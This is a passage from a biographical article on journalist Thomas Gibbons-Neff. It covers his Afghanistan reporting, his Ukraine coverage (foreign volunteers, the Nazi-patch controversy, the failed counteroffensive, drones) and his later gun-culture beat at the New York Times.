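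The danger to Akbary is the best justification for staying silent in the room. Gibbons-Neff said that the nervousness he felt around the Taliban was many times greater for Afghans, and a reporter should not risk a colleague's safety to ease his own conscience. That danger is a weaker reason for not telling Gulab later. The article appeared the following month under Gibbons-Neff's name, so anyone who might take revenge could learn the truth there. Akbary had Gulab's number, and they could have called him from somewhere safe before publication. In January 2022 Gibbons-Neff did not know whether Gulab had read the article, but he was not worried and hoped to meet him again.

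Gibbons-Neff went looking for Gulab on the 2026 trip, according to Generation Jihad. Moradian wrote for Middle East Forum that Gibbons-Neff apologised to some of his former enemies.

### His judgement of the war

Gibbons-Neff told Fresh Air that the US government and military had been misguided "year after year". He thought they began with good intentions but planned and executed badly. By the time reports reached the president, he said, generals were repeating talking points that nobody really believed. His main example was Marja and its "government in a box".

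His reporting, particularly the April investigation, is good evidence of the failure. The United States had spent more than $70 billion on Afghan forces that were buying their own sniper rifles on the black market. Showing that the generals did not believe what they were saying is harder, and he offered no evidence of that in the interview. Some of them may have been sincere but wrong.

He was less certain when Terry Gross asked what the war had accomplished. He mentioned the Afghans who had gone to school, the new infrastructure and the mobile networks that brought information to rural areas. He also mentioned the dead, including villagers nobody abroad would ever hear about, and said he had never worked out the answer. Mashal had a similar view as an Afghan. He belonged to an urban generation that had gained a great deal from those twenty years, while many young people in the countryside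 had known little except war.

Gibbons-Neff also doubted the Taliban's promises. In early 2022 they said that all girls could return to school that spring. He described the movement as hard-line at its core and did not expect its view of women to change much. He was right, since the Taliban have continued to exclude girls from secondary school.

Gibbons-Neff told Gross that his two deployments gave him no head start as a correspondent in Afghanistan, though people often assume they did. The Marines had trained him to survive roadside bombs and kill the Taliban, and most of what they taught about the country was in laminated pamphlets that stayed at the bottom of his bag. He said an infantryman concentrates on keeping himself and his friends alive, and so learns about violence but very little about the people around him. He became a reporter partly to find out what he had missed, and compared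 the job to a time machine that could take him back to Marja.

### Bureau chief

Gibbons-Neff had become acting bureau chief at the height of the August crisis. The Times reopened its Kabul office in early 2022 and made his appointment permanent, as Ahmed reported on 3 February. Goldbaum returned as a correspondent, and veteran reporter David Zucchino continued to make extended visits.

In April he was one of 12 finalists for international reporting in the Livingston Awards, which honour journalists under 35. Wallace House's *Announcing the 2022 Livingston Award Finalists* (2022) lists 52 finalists across three categories, chosen from more than 450 entries. His entry was three articles under the title *A Former Marine Turned Journalist Witnesses the End of the Afghan War* (2022).

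## What did Gibbons-Neff report from Ukraine, and what came next?

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, three weeks after the Times made Gibbons-Neff its permanent bureau chief in Kabul. He began covering the war that year and continued on and off for two years, he told The Reload in March 2025. WNYC listed him as the Times's Ukraine correspondent when he appeared on its Brian Lehrer Show on 14 December 2023.

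### The American volunteers

In the first days of the invasion, President Volodymyr Zelensky invited foreigners to fight, and Ukraine set up an International Legion for them. Gibbons-Neff and another Times reporter, Justin Scheck, investigated the Americans who went. *U.S. Volunteers in Ukraine Who Lie, Waste and Bicker* (Scheck and Gibbons-Neff, 2023) reported that people who would not be allowed near the battlefield in a US-led war were active at the front, with ready access to American weapons.

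According to the summary in The Daily Beast's *American Volunteer Fighters in Ukraine Lied About Military Experience*, some of the volunteers had lied about their military experience, some had misused donations, and at least one had defected to Russia. The investigation also found that many volunteers had acted heroically or raised money for supplies.

The reporters used the Legion's internal documents, which showed that it was struggling and that recruitment had stagnated. The Counter Extremism Project's *Stolen Valor* (2023) reproduces the article's passage about these documents and dates the article to 25 March. The project, a Washington group that studies extremist movements, had written that month that many people regarded some of the Legion's members as unfit for their duties. The Times quoted this criticism, so the project was one of the article's sources and can't count as independent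 confirmation.

The best-supported case is James Vasquez, an American volunteer who admitted that his account of his military service was false. "I had to tell a million lies to get ahead," he said. War History Online reports that four foreign fighters and volunteers later told Business Insider that his lying had been an open secret. Such claims are easy to make afterwards, but if they are right, Vasquez stayed in the war although people around him knew he was lying, which would support the article's larger point about poor screening. The article is weaker evidence of how common such people were, because the reporters were looking for problems and many volunteers had served well.

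### The dispute over Nazi symbols

President Vladimir Putin gave "de-Nazification" as one of his reasons for invading, which made any Nazi emblem on a Ukrainian uniform useful to Russia. In June 2023 the Times published an article by Gibbons-Neff headlined "Nazi Symbols on Ukraine's Front Lines Highlight Thorny Issues of History". He reported that some Ukrainian soldiers wore patches with Nazi symbols and that Ukrainian authorities had deleted social media posts showing them. He related the patches to Ukraine's history of occupation by both the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany, and noted that some Russian soldiers wore Nazi-style patches too.

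The Bulwark's *Ukrainian Troops and Nazi Symbols?* gives the fullest account of the emblems and the reaction. The article's examples were the Black Sun, an old runic design that the Nazis sometimes used, and the Totenkopf, a skull and crossbones that several Nazi units wore. None was a swastika or the lightning bolts of the SS, the Nazi party's armed force. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that monitors antisemitism, classes the Nazi version of the Totenkopf as a hate symbol but does not automatically treat the Black Sun as one. Its spokesman, Jack Hyman, told the Times that a patch alone was not enough to judge the wearer or the Ukrainian army. A Ukrainian press officer who wore a Totenkopf said he did not think of it as a Nazi image.

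Critics on the American right accused the Times of a double standard. Laura Ingraham of Fox News said the paper found white supremacists everywhere in the United States but treated Ukrainian soldiers with nuance. The news site Breitbart mocked the article for comparing the patches to the Confederate flag, which some Southerners describe as a symbol of regional pride.

Criticism also came from the left. Bryce Greene of the media-watch group FAIR, whose critique ScheerPost (2023) republished, objected that the paper seemed to worry mainly that the patches might help Russian propaganda. That worry appeared in the line under the headline. Editors usually write such lines, but Greene also criticised Gibbons-Neff by name for dismissing the idea that Ukraine needed de-Nazification.

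The journalist Matt Taibbi objected to a different detail. According to the article, a Ukrainian press officer said that journalists had asked soldiers to take off Nazi insignia before posing for photographs. Taibbi called this "a new level of insanity". The complaint is serious, because a photographer who makes such a request is removing evidence from the picture. But the public learned of the practice from Gibbons-Neff's article, which weakens the charge that he was covering for the soldiers.

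The Bulwark, an American political magazine, conceded that the Times might have given Ukrainians more benefit of the doubt than it gives Southerners with Confederate flags. But it thought the nuance was appropriate because the far right had very little political influence in Ukraine, and confirmed sightings of Nazi imagery were rare among thousands of photographs and films of soldiers. That rarity is less reassuring if some soldiers removed their patches for the camera, but the magazine argued that most of the images came from settings where nobody could have told them to do so.

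In *Why some Ukrainian soldiers use Nazi-related insignia*, the Ukrainian defence reporter Illia Ponomarenko explains the practice without mentioning the Times. He says soldiers in many countries collect patches and treat German wartime emblems as signs of a formidable army, while ignoring the crimes committed under them. In 2012, US Marine snipers got into trouble over a photograph of themselves with an SS flag in Afghanistan. Ponomarenko accepts that far-right groups founded the Azov Battalion, one of Ukraine's best-known units, but says the army later absorbed it and largely separated it from those origins. He still wants soldiers punished severely for wearing the insignia.

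Nobody in the dispute had a count of the soldiers who wore such patches, so the evidence supports Gibbons-Neff's finding that some did but cannot show how many shared the beliefs behind the patches. He does not appear to have answered his critics publicly.

### Infantry and artillery

Gibbons-Neff also reported on the fighting itself. He embedded with Ukrainian troops and attended courses at their sniper schools, where some of the students were women. He gave his longest description of the war on the ground in WNYC's December 2023 interview, *Ukraine Updates*, which was prompted by a new Times article, "U.S. and Ukraine Search for a New Strategy After Failed Counteroffensive". He said that several colleagues in Washington had written the article and that he thought his was the last name on it.

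The counteroffensive had begun in June 2023. Ukrainian forces planned to push south and cut the supply lines between western Russia and Crimea, which Russia had occupied since 2014. The Russians had learned from their defeats in 2022, when Ukraine drove them out of large areas in the north-east and around Kherson. They laid minefields and dug more trenches, and the Ukrainians had to attack across flat, open fields. The advance faded over the summer.

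He described what followed as "mass on mass", with two big armies fighting until one runs short of men or shells. Soldiers at the front had told him of Russian units that waited for the Ukrainians to use up their ammunition and then walked into the trench. Russia could keep up this kind of fighting for longer because its population is roughly three times Ukraine's. Ukraine was relying on older recruits. Gibbons-Neff said he thought it had lowered the age of conscription from 27 to 25 earlier that year, but Zelensky did not sign that change into law until April 2024.

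Most of the killing power came from artillery because neither air force could safely fly over the front, where surface-to-air missiles would shoot the jets down. The Russians had instead developed glide bombs, which planes can release from far away, while Ukrainian pilots flew in and out at very low altitude. A caller argued that the United States had condemned Ukraine to trench warfare by withholding F-16 fighters and not training pilots from the beginning. Gibbons-Neff called this argument "a red herring". He said that if Washington sent 20 F-16s, they would have to stay far behind the lines, like the aircraft Ukraine already had.

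Gibbons-Neff's answer is convincing for 20 aircraft, but the caller had in mind an air force able to destroy the missile defences and get the army moving. Gibbons-Neff did not say whether a larger fleet with well-trained pilots could have done that.

Putin had announced that morning that 617,000 Russian troops were fighting in Ukraine. Gibbons-Neff said that troop and casualty figures from officials on either side are hard to verify and always misleading. The Times's latest estimates were 150,000 Ukrainian casualties and more than 300,000 Russian, counting both dead and wounded. He warned that the intelligence agencies that produce such estimates usually have low confidence in them, and he thought the true totals were probably higher.

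According to the article, the Americans wanted Ukraine to concentrate on defence in 2024, while the Ukrainians wanted to keep attacking, with long-range strikes or another offensive. Washington was sending a three-star general to Kyiv for long stays, and officers from both countries planned to work out a strategy in war games in Germany. Gibbons-Neff doubted that the Americans had the answer. They had never fought a war with so much artillery, so many drones and no control of the air, and he thought the Ukrainians should be teaching them. He admitted that watching the United States work with the Afghan military had left him jaded. His point about experience still holds, because American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan could nearly always call in aircraft.

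Another caller passed on a friend's claims that the West had sabotaged an early peace deal and that the Western media were hiding how badly things were going for Ukraine. Gibbons-Neff said that early negotiations had come to nothing and that Russia was the aggressor. He did not go through the evidence on the talks, which was more a subject for his colleagues who covered diplomacy. The claim about the media did not fit his own interview, much of which he had just spent describing a failed Ukrainian offensive.

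### Drones

The pilot of an FPV drone steers by live video from its nose. If the drone carries explosives, the pilot can chase a vehicle or fly into a trench, and the drone blows up with its target. Other soldiers can watch the same video. Tamar Jacoby, writing for the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, visited a house near Sloviansk in eastern Ukraine where five men were monitoring feeds from about three dozen FPV drones over the front, 15 miles away. The men were searching for any sign of an advance, but the screens showed no fighters or vehicles because both armies had learned to hide them.

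By the summer of 2025, drones dominated the front. Reuters' *Enter the kill zone* (2025) opens with a Ukrainian platoon commander, leaving for medical treatment, who describes the war as "Drones, drones, drones."

Gibbons-Neff had left by then, and drones were a smaller part of what he said about the war in 2023. The December article noted that Russia had increased its advantage in firepower with a fleet of battlefield drones, many of them from Iran, according to American officials. That detail is of little use for understanding FPV drones, because Iran's best-known export to Russia, the Shahed, flies to coordinates that its crew enters before launch, while a pilot guides an FPV drone all the way. On WNYC he said the number of drones overhead was one of the things that made the war new, but he did not discuss how they worked or describe any autonomy. His 2013 column on drones was also about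 the people operating them. Gibbons-Neff has no known public position on autonomous weapons or AI.

### Why he left war coverage

Gibbons-Neff told The Reload that he came out of Ukraine a little freaked out and that some of what he covered there had taken a mental toll. He described the strain as being on alert all the time. He still wanted to be useful to the paper. His ability to move around in dangerous places had been part of his value as a war correspondent, and he asked himself what else in his background might help. He had grown up shooting, had fought as an infantryman and owned a gun.

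He therefore proposed a gun-culture beat to the Times's senior editors. The national editor told him she had been looking for someone to cover it. He thinks the paper had been open to such coverage for some time but lacked the people, because mass shootings, crime and court cases took up so much of its reporters' attention.

### The gun-culture beat

The beat began in late 2024 with an essay about his own history with guns, which Bearing Arms' *New York Times Reporter Talks About His Own Gun Ownership* (2024) quotes at length. When Gibbons-Neff was nine, his father took him to the locked gun cabinet in his grandfather's basement, and later let him fire a .22 rifle at a paper target. After leaving the Marines, he bought an AR-15. He hoped, "maybe naïvely", that this history made him the right person to explain a part of the country where the Times had little foothold. He wanted to be a bridge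 between people who distrust the paper's coverage of gun ownership and people who have never handled a gun.

A writer at the gun-rights site Bearing Arms was sceptical. Gibbons-Neff had written that law-abiding gun owners must live under the weight of mass shootings and that others ask them to reckon with these crimes. The writer replied that he had nothing to reckon with, because neither he nor his guns had done anything. He considered this a basic belief among the people Gibbons-Neff wanted to reach, and told Gibbons-Neff to prove his good intentions in his reporting.

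The disagreement is partly about wording. Gibbons-Neff was describing a pressure that gun owners face and did not say they were guilty of anything. But the reply showed that a phrase that sounds sympathetic to Times readers can sound like an accusation to gun owners.

His method comes from foreign reporting. Few Americans have been to southern Afghanistan, so a correspondent there has to help readers understand the place and its people. He thinks many Times subscribers know roughly as little about gun owners. He would rather spend time with a community than drop in for a day. He also avoids reminding readers in every article that killers have used AR-15s in mass shootings. He told The Reload that readers already know that and he would rather use the space for the story.

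This might seem to contradict his essay, where he wrote that it was almost impossible to discuss the appeal of guns without also discussing gun violence, but he treats violence as a major part of the beat that need not appear in every piece, and he expected to cover mass shootings again. A series of friendly portraits could still leave other reporters to cover the harm. His early articles were on the lighter side, covering "guntubers", who make YouTube videos about firearms, and Rooftop Defense, a gun business that sells to people outside the traditional market. In the second article, he reported that dealers make much of their money from accessories because guns bring in little profit, and that some release products in limited batches, as sneaker companies do.

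Persuading people to talk was harder than finding subjects. Gibbons-Neff said a gun company can lose customers just by appearing in the Times, because customers assume the company agrees with the paper's editorials in favour of gun control. He shows potential sources his earlier articles and lets them decide. The Reload's *New York Times Gun Culture Reporter Thomas Gibbons-Neff On His New Beat* (2025) reports that he intended to earn gun owners' trust mainly through what he published. In April 2025 he was a guest on the podcast of A Better Way 2A, a gun-rights group, in an episode covering war reporting, mental health and new gun owners.

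Gun writers' early response was better than Gibbons-Neff might have feared. Stephen Gutowski of The Reload, who had complained for years that big newspapers had no gun reporters, thought the articles fair. The newsletter Open Source Defense jokingly named the Times the best new gun publication. Users of one online forum mocked the paper for discovering guntubers fifteen years late, but several of Gibbons-Neff's colleagues told him they had never heard of guntubers, which suggests he had judged his main audience correctly. Gun writers' praise can't show whether he was tough enough on the industry, and he expected other readers to complain that he wasn't.

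In May 2025 he returned to the war in Ukraine with an article about Americans who re-enact it. In November he reported on tests of blast exposure at an indoor shooting range, covering the physical risks of shooting more directly than his first articles had. Blast exposure comes from the pressure wave that hits a shooter's body each time a gun fires, and walls can reflect that wave back.

### Brandon Herrera and the current role

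In early 2025, Gibbons-Neff said that the political and legislative side of guns scared him a little because writing about it with authority takes so much knowledge. A year later, he took on the subject with his Times colleague Charles Homans, writing about Brandon Herrera, a gun YouTuber known as The AK Guy who was running for Congress in Texas's 23rd district.

Homans explained the choice of subject in The Reload's *Gun Politics in the Era of Guntuber Candidates* (2026). He sees Herrera as representing a new phase of American gun culture. Guntubers built an audience, then turned it into a business, and some now want political power. He and Gutowski also discussed the limits of online fame. Herrera had done better than his lack of political experience would suggest, but not as well as online enthusiasm implied, and his years of provocative videos gave his opponents plenty to use against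 him.

Cam Edwards of Bearing Arms was among those who criticised the article. Homans said he understood why gun-rights advocates distrust the Times and that he tries to be honest and straightforward. He was speaking for himself, and Gibbons-Neff might have answered differently.

It is unclear whether Gibbons-Neff still had the gun beat in December 2026. The Herrera article shows him working on it that March, and he travelled to Afghanistan in May. Moradian called him a former Times correspondent that year, which could mean either that he had left the paper or only that he had left his old post in Kabul. The second reading is more likely, since Moradian blamed the Times for the article that came out of the trip.
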